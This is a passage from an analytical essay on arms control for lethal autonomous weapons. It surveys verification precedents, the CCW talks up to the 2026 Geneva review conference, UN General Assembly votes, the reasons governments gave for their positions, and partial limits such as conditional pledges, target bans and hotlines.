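Agreements without inspectors are common. Wan and colleagues examined 128 arms control treaties signed between 1817 and 2021 and found that nearly 40 per cent had no oversight. They counted 17 agreements with independent verification from the 1990s and none from the 2000s. They think such agreements need mutual trust, which has gone. A broader survey in War on the Rocks found that arms control is also possible when relations are tense.

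An arms treaty may work even without verification. States have respected the 1995 CCW protocol banning blinding lasers, although it has no measures for checking compliance. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) attributes this partly to how little military capability armies give up under the ban. The protocol prohibits lasers designed to blind permanently but allows "dazzlers", which blind soldiers temporarily and also put them out of action.

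Scharre and Lamberth find that simple, complete bans have generally done better than rules about how to use a weapon. States tried to restrict submarines and bombers to certain targets, but the restrictions collapsed in wartime. Many of the successful bans covered weapons that were not very useful, so they are weak evidence that states would give up useful ones. Poison gas is a better test, because it slows an army even when the soldiers have masks. Germany used gas extensively in the Second World War but never against a power that could reply in kind.

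Fear of retaliation in kind deters an army only if its victims can tell what was done to them. Soldiers know when they have been gassed, and army doctors would notice a wave of permanent blindness, but a soldier attacked by a drone usually cannot tell whether a person chose the target. This is the main reason to doubt that a general ban on autonomous weapons would hold without inspectors, as the ban on blinding lasers has. Another reason is that autonomy is more useful to armies than permanent blinding was.

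Drones have a substitute comparable to the dazzler, however. A weapon that finishes an attack on a vehicle its pilot has already marked provides much of the benefit of autonomy. If a treaty allowed such weapons and banned only those that search for their own targets, armies near the front would give up less and have less reason to cheat. The substitute works badly where the pilot never sees the target, as might happen with a fleet far out in the Taiwan Strait.

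The wording of a ban also matters. In 1899 states banned shells that spread poison gas, and in the First World War Germany released gas from canisters instead. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that early bans should describe a weapon's purpose, as the laser protocol does, because nobody can predict the technical details. A ban on weapons designed to find and attack people without an operator would follow that advice. It would restrict armies little in the Taiwan Strait, where the targets are ships, but more in Ukraine, where armies use drones to hunt individual soldiers every day.

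## What states have agreed and refused

A government that builds autonomous weapons only because its rivals do should welcome a limit that binds those rivals too. A government's conduct in negotiations is therefore some evidence of whether its rivals' weapons are its real reason for building its own. This evidence is imperfect because nobody has yet offered states a limit they could verify, and a government may sincerely refuse a treaty because it expects others to cheat. But such a government could ask for verification or propose a narrower limit that needs less of it.

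### From the first talks to 2023

In November 2013 the parties to the CCW decided to discuss lethal autonomous weapons, and they met informally from 2014 to 2016. Since 2017 they have worked through a Group of Governmental Experts, which is open to all parties and decides by consensus. The United States wrote in a 2017 paper for the group, *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, that the law of war already provided "a robust and coherent system of regulation". It has kept to that view under both Republican and Democratic presidents.

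In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles, including that the law of war applies fully to these weapons, that people remain responsible for decisions to use them, and that states should consider the risk of terrorists acquiring them. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel could all accept the principles because none required a state to give up a weapon.

Delegations also discussed options for what should come next, ranging from a binding treaty to no new legal measures, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The review conference of December 2021 could not agree to open negotiations. Two years later the parties asked the group of experts to draft "a set of elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The group's mandate, reprinted in United Nations (2025), required it to adopt its report by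 consensus and limited its meetings to ten days a year.

### Declarations, votes and summits

In February 2023, at a summit on military AI in The Hague, the United States proposed a Political Declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy. A State Department spokesman told Breaking Defense (2023) that it was "not the right time" to negotiate a binding treaty. The magazine summarised the American worry as being that a treaty would hamper useful technology in the countries that complied. This is close to step 4 of the adversary argument, that no reliable agreement could limit both sides, but the wording is the magazine's.

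The declaration's ten measures cover every military use of AI, according to a 2024 US submission to the UN secretary-general. Governments that endorse it say they will, for example, test their systems, train the people who use them and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, including Britain, France, Japan, South Korea, Israel and Ukraine, but China, Russia and India had not. The measures largely follow Pentagon policy, so the United States gave up little by proposing them, and no one checks whether the other 57 comply.

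The UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, has also voted for resolutions on autonomous weapons. In 2023 it asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views, in 2024 it arranged consultations in New York, and in 2025 it urged the CCW parties to finish their draft elements with a view to negotiations.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | United States | Russia | China | Israel |
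|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | For | Against | Abstained | Abstained |
| December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | For | Against | Abstained | Abstained |
| December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Against | Against | Abstained | Against |

States risked little in these votes because the resolutions are not binding. Russia opposed even a request for governments' opinions, and so did India in 2023, though it abstained a year later. The United States switched its vote in 2025, after a change of president, and voted the same way as Russia. Russia had begun using the V2U drone by then, but alarm about that drone would have given the American government more reason to support limits on it.

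In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Peru and affirmed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments could agree to this without a way to verify it because neither seems to have wanted a machine to launch its missiles, so neither expected to lose anything if the other lied. The statement does not cover AI in the systems that warn of an attack and advise a president on how to respond. The first version of the American declaration included a similar commitment on nuclear weapons, but the final version of November 2023 omitted it.

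Support for voluntary documents has since fallen. The United States and China backed the call to action issued in The Hague in 2023. About 60 states endorsed the next summit's document in Seoul in 2024, this time without China. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 states present signed a list of 20 principles. Britain, France, South Korea and Ukraine signed, but the United States and China did not. Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, said that governments were in a prisoner's dilemma, wanting responsible limits but unwilling to restrict themselves more than their adversaries. The principles were not binding, however, so signing them would not have stopped a government from responding to a rival.

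### The week in Geneva

The experts finished their work in September 2026, ten weeks before the CCW's Seventh Review Conference. On 4 September, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that diplomats were unsure whether they would reach any agreement, but the group adopted a report early the next morning. The report included an agreed description of a lethal autonomous weapon, which the talks had lacked for a decade. It also called for control and human judgement, measures to reduce risks, and people to remain accountable.

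At a preparatory meeting that month, Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* (2026), an automatic transcript of its sessions. The United States and Russia both welcomed the report.

At the same meeting, Russia's delegate objected to "accusatory, politicized statements" against states by observers such as campaign groups and the European Union. Russia let them take part that week but refused to set a precedent. The same dispute had already kept the parties from confirming their rules of procedure in 2024, when the United States was among the states that wanted observers present, according to Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament talks.

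On 16 November Russia blocked the review conference's agenda over the same issue (Arete News, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026). According to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026), delegates continued informally without the observers, so outsiders know about the rest of the week mainly from what diplomats told reporters.

Most states wanted to negotiate a binding protocol to the CCW, like the one on blinding lasers. The seven states that led the push wanted to finish within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). A proposal with a 2028 deadline had wider support. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account of what happened to that proposal. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so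 his remarks on motives should be read with caution.

| When | Text under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mostly specify and codify existing law |
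| Friday night | A plain protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions "with the presumption of a protocol", then the same without the presumption |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| By 3:30 | "Elaborate" instead of "negotiate", with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

States that wanted a treaty made most of these concessions to win over Russia and the United States. According to Stanciuc, a Brazilian diplomat told Politico that these states feared leaving with nothing. By 2:00 they had already given up the promise that the result would be binding. Russia still refused the word "negotiate", though it could have vetoed any resulting text. Its head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had not authorised him to accept negotiations of any kind.

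The conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". According to Jurist, a legal news service, a group of experts will meet in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, told AFP that the group should work out which weapons the law of war already forbids and which ones states may keep under regulation (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026).

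"Elaborate" is a weaker word than the majority wanted, but diplomats have drafted binding treaties under mandates that use it. In 2019 the General Assembly accepted a Russian proposal to set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and it adopted the finished convention five years later. That mandate specified a convention, whereas the Geneva text leaves the legal form open. The new task still goes further than the old one, because the experts must now write an instrument and not just elements of one. Løvold concludes that Russia and the United States got what they sought. This is largely right for Russia, but the United States had asked for five years of work on a document that would certainly be non-binding.

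### The reasons they gave

The positions of seven governments are especially relevant to the adversary argument, because each government has autonomous weapons, is well placed to build them, or faces a rival that is.

| State | Position in 2026 | Main reason given | Was a rival the reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Five more years of talks on non-binding rules | Existing law is enough, and autonomy can spare civilians | At most indirectly |
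| Russia | No negotiations | Existing law is enough, and states should choose their own form of human control | No |
| Israel | Opposed binding rules | In earlier talks, existing law and the weapons' possible benefits | Not openly |
| China | A mandate that every party could accept | Balance between security and humanitarian concerns | No |
| Britain | Reportedly resisted binding rules | Keeping a broad consensus | No |
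| India | More deliberation | Changing technology and states' "different security realities" | Hinted at |
| Ukraine | Signed voluntary declarations | The war with Russia affects every choice it makes | Yes, though mostly outside these talks |

*US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) quotes at length from a working paper of 4 November that sets out the American case. American officials argued that governments can adopt and update non-binding rules faster than a treaty, and that a treaty would create separate legal regimes applying only to the states that ratified it. The second argument could conceal a worry about rivals, since the United States might ratify a treaty that Russia did not. But voluntary rules would restrain Russia even less. An official who believed that rivals accept fewer limits would want stronger rules for them, or a treaty that took effect only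 if they joined.

Russia's delegate said in September that he saw no "convincing arguments" for new restrictions. He spoke of balancing humanitarian concerns with states' legitimate defence interests, which could include defence against a rival, though the phrase doesn't name one. The view that existing law is sufficient doesn't depend on what weapons NATO has, so a Russian government that held it would oppose a treaty even if it had no enemies.

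India came closest to citing rivals. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate said that states "inhabit different security realities" and that rules should not impede legitimate research. He also warned against stigmatising new technology and against parallel sets of rules. India borders two armed rivals, so the point about security is fair, but it is as much a reason for a treaty that binds all three countries as for having no treaty.

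Israel, the United States and Russia opposed binding rules, according to The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. Israeli delegates have argued in past sessions that the weapons might bring military and humanitarian advantages. According to Stanciuc, two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey had also resisted. In September, Britain's delegate had publicly asked for a way forward that could "command broad support", which in practice gives the least willing government a great deal of influence.

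China was more open to new rules in its September statements. Its delegate supported "continuous development of rules" for new technologies, but asked only for a mandate that everyone could accept and set no deadline. This fits China's 2018 and 2022 proposals, which favoured a ban but defined the banned weapons narrowly. It also fits the abstentions in New York, since China prefers the forum where it has a veto.

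Ukraine has the strongest claim to the adversary argument, but neither Løvold nor Politico names it among the states that resisted a treaty. It also has a particular reason to doubt Russian promises. In 1994 it agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory in return for Russia's promise to respect its borders, which Russia later broke.

In Geneva, then, the governments that cite adversaries at home mostly argued that existing law is adequate. Bächle and Bareis noticed the same difference between audiences in American papers published before 2022. Diplomats may prefer not to accuse the people they need to persuade, so silence about rivals does not prove that governments were unconcerned about them. The silence still makes negotiation harder, because negotiators can answer a worry about cheating with inspections or conditions but have nothing comparable to offer a government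 that says no new rule is needed. Neither the American paper, as Edwards describes it, nor Russia's September statements proposed a way to verify a limit.

### Smaller limits

States could adopt several partial limits short of a general ban. Each would address a different part of the adversary argument, and some would require little trust.

A conditional pledge is a promise to hold back for as long as others do. In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere so long as other states did not. The treaty banning such tests followed within two months. The pledge needed no agreement, so it avoided step 4, and it was safe because fallout would have revealed a Soviet test. The United States has said it "may be compelled" to build autonomous weapons, which sounds similar but promises no restraint. A conditional pledge on autonomous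 weapons would name the weapon and the evidence of a rival's use that would end the restraint. Wreckage without a radio, like that of the later V2Us, could be such evidence.

No first use is a narrower promise, under which a state may build and store the weapons but use them only after an enemy has. Several countries ratified the 1925 ban on poison gas on terms that amounted to no first use. The promise suits a state that relies on a forecast claim, because the state would be ready if the forecast came true. Neither side would need to inspect the other's depots, though both would need to recognise an autonomous attack when it happened. The promise would not work for a state with an offset claim, such as Taiwan, which would want its drones to sink landing ships whether or not China had used any autonomous weapon first.

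A limit on targets would suit Taiwan better. Edwards reports that the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, has called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Such a ban would still allow the weapons to be used against ships and missiles, so it would reduce the disadvantage in step 2, that a state without them would be badly placed against its rival. It might be easier to agree in peacetime, between states that expect to fight at sea, than during a land war like the one in Ukraine, where many of the targets are soldiers.

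Governments could also tell each other more. Since 1988 Washington and Moscow have had an agreement to give at least a day's notice before launching a long-range ballistic missile, so that neither mistakes a test for an attack. Similar notice of large swarm exercises would reduce some of the guesswork about step 1, the claim that the other side has or will have the weapons. In September the American delegate suggested, as a confidence-building measure, that states voluntarily exchange information on how they apply the law of war to autonomous weapons. India made a similar suggestion. States could use such exchanges to check claims that a rival accepts fewer limits, provided that they shared their actual rules and not just their principles. The Pentagon could begin by saying how many weapons have passed its senior review.

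A state can accept the whole adversary argument and still want a hotline for incidents, because a hotline deals with what may happen after both sides have armed, such as a drone sinking a patrol boat that nobody meant to attack. In 1972, at the height of their naval rivalry, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for avoiding incidents between their warships. A hotline helps only if both sides use it, however. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart.

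### A treaty that major powers might not join

States that want binding rules can also leave the consensus process by three main routes. Le Poidevin reported that Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch chair of the expert group, warned in March 2026 that some states might pursue a breakaway treaty if the talks failed.

One route stays inside the CCW. Under Article 8 of the convention, the UN must convene a conference open to all states if a majority of the parties, currently 65, agree to a proposal for a new protocol, as Stop Killer Robots (2026) explains. More than 70 countries have said they are ready to negotiate, according to Edwards, up from the 42 that signed a joint statement in September 2025. Some of the 70 may not be parties, however. Russia could not stop such a conference from meeting, but it might still be able to block the result, because the article requires states to adopt new protocols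 "in the same manner" as the convention, which they adopted by consensus in 1980.

States could also pursue a treaty on autonomous weapons through the General Assembly. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that required consensus, and within a week the assembly adopted the same text by vote. China abstained but joined the treaty in 2020. This suggests that major powers might later join a treaty that begins without them, though the Arms Trade Treaty required China only to control its exports, not to give up a weapon.

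States could also write a treaty among themselves, as they did with the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines. The United States, Russia, China and India never joined it, but it still seems to have affected some outsiders. The United States, for example, hardly used such mines in the three decades after the 1991 Gulf War. But in 2025, after more than a decade in the treaty, five NATO members that border Russia (Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland) gave notice that they were leaving. They had come to fear an invasion, and argued that Russia had become more dangerous and was not bound by the ban.

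A treaty on autonomous weapons without Russia would probably face the same pressure. It would work best among states that do not expect to fight a non-member, and those are mostly the states with the least use for the weapons. It could still set a public standard and make suppliers more cautious. Russia, the United States, India and South Korea all say that the CCW should remain the forum. South Korea's delegate gave the best reason, which is that rules won't be effective without the major states. But the CCW won't produce effective rules either if the major states use its consensus rule to prevent negotiations.

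Treaty drafters could deal with the fear of one-sided restraint more directly. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it, so none of them has to accept the full obligation before its rivals do. It has not come into force because several of the 44, including the United States, China and India, have not ratified it. Even so, North Korea is the only state known to have carried out a nuclear test explosion in the quarter-century after 1998. A similar clause naming the United States, Russia and China would let each sign a treaty on autonomous weapons without being bound alone. The clause would not solve verification, but it would remove the objection that only willing states would be restrained. None of the seven governments appears to have proposed one.
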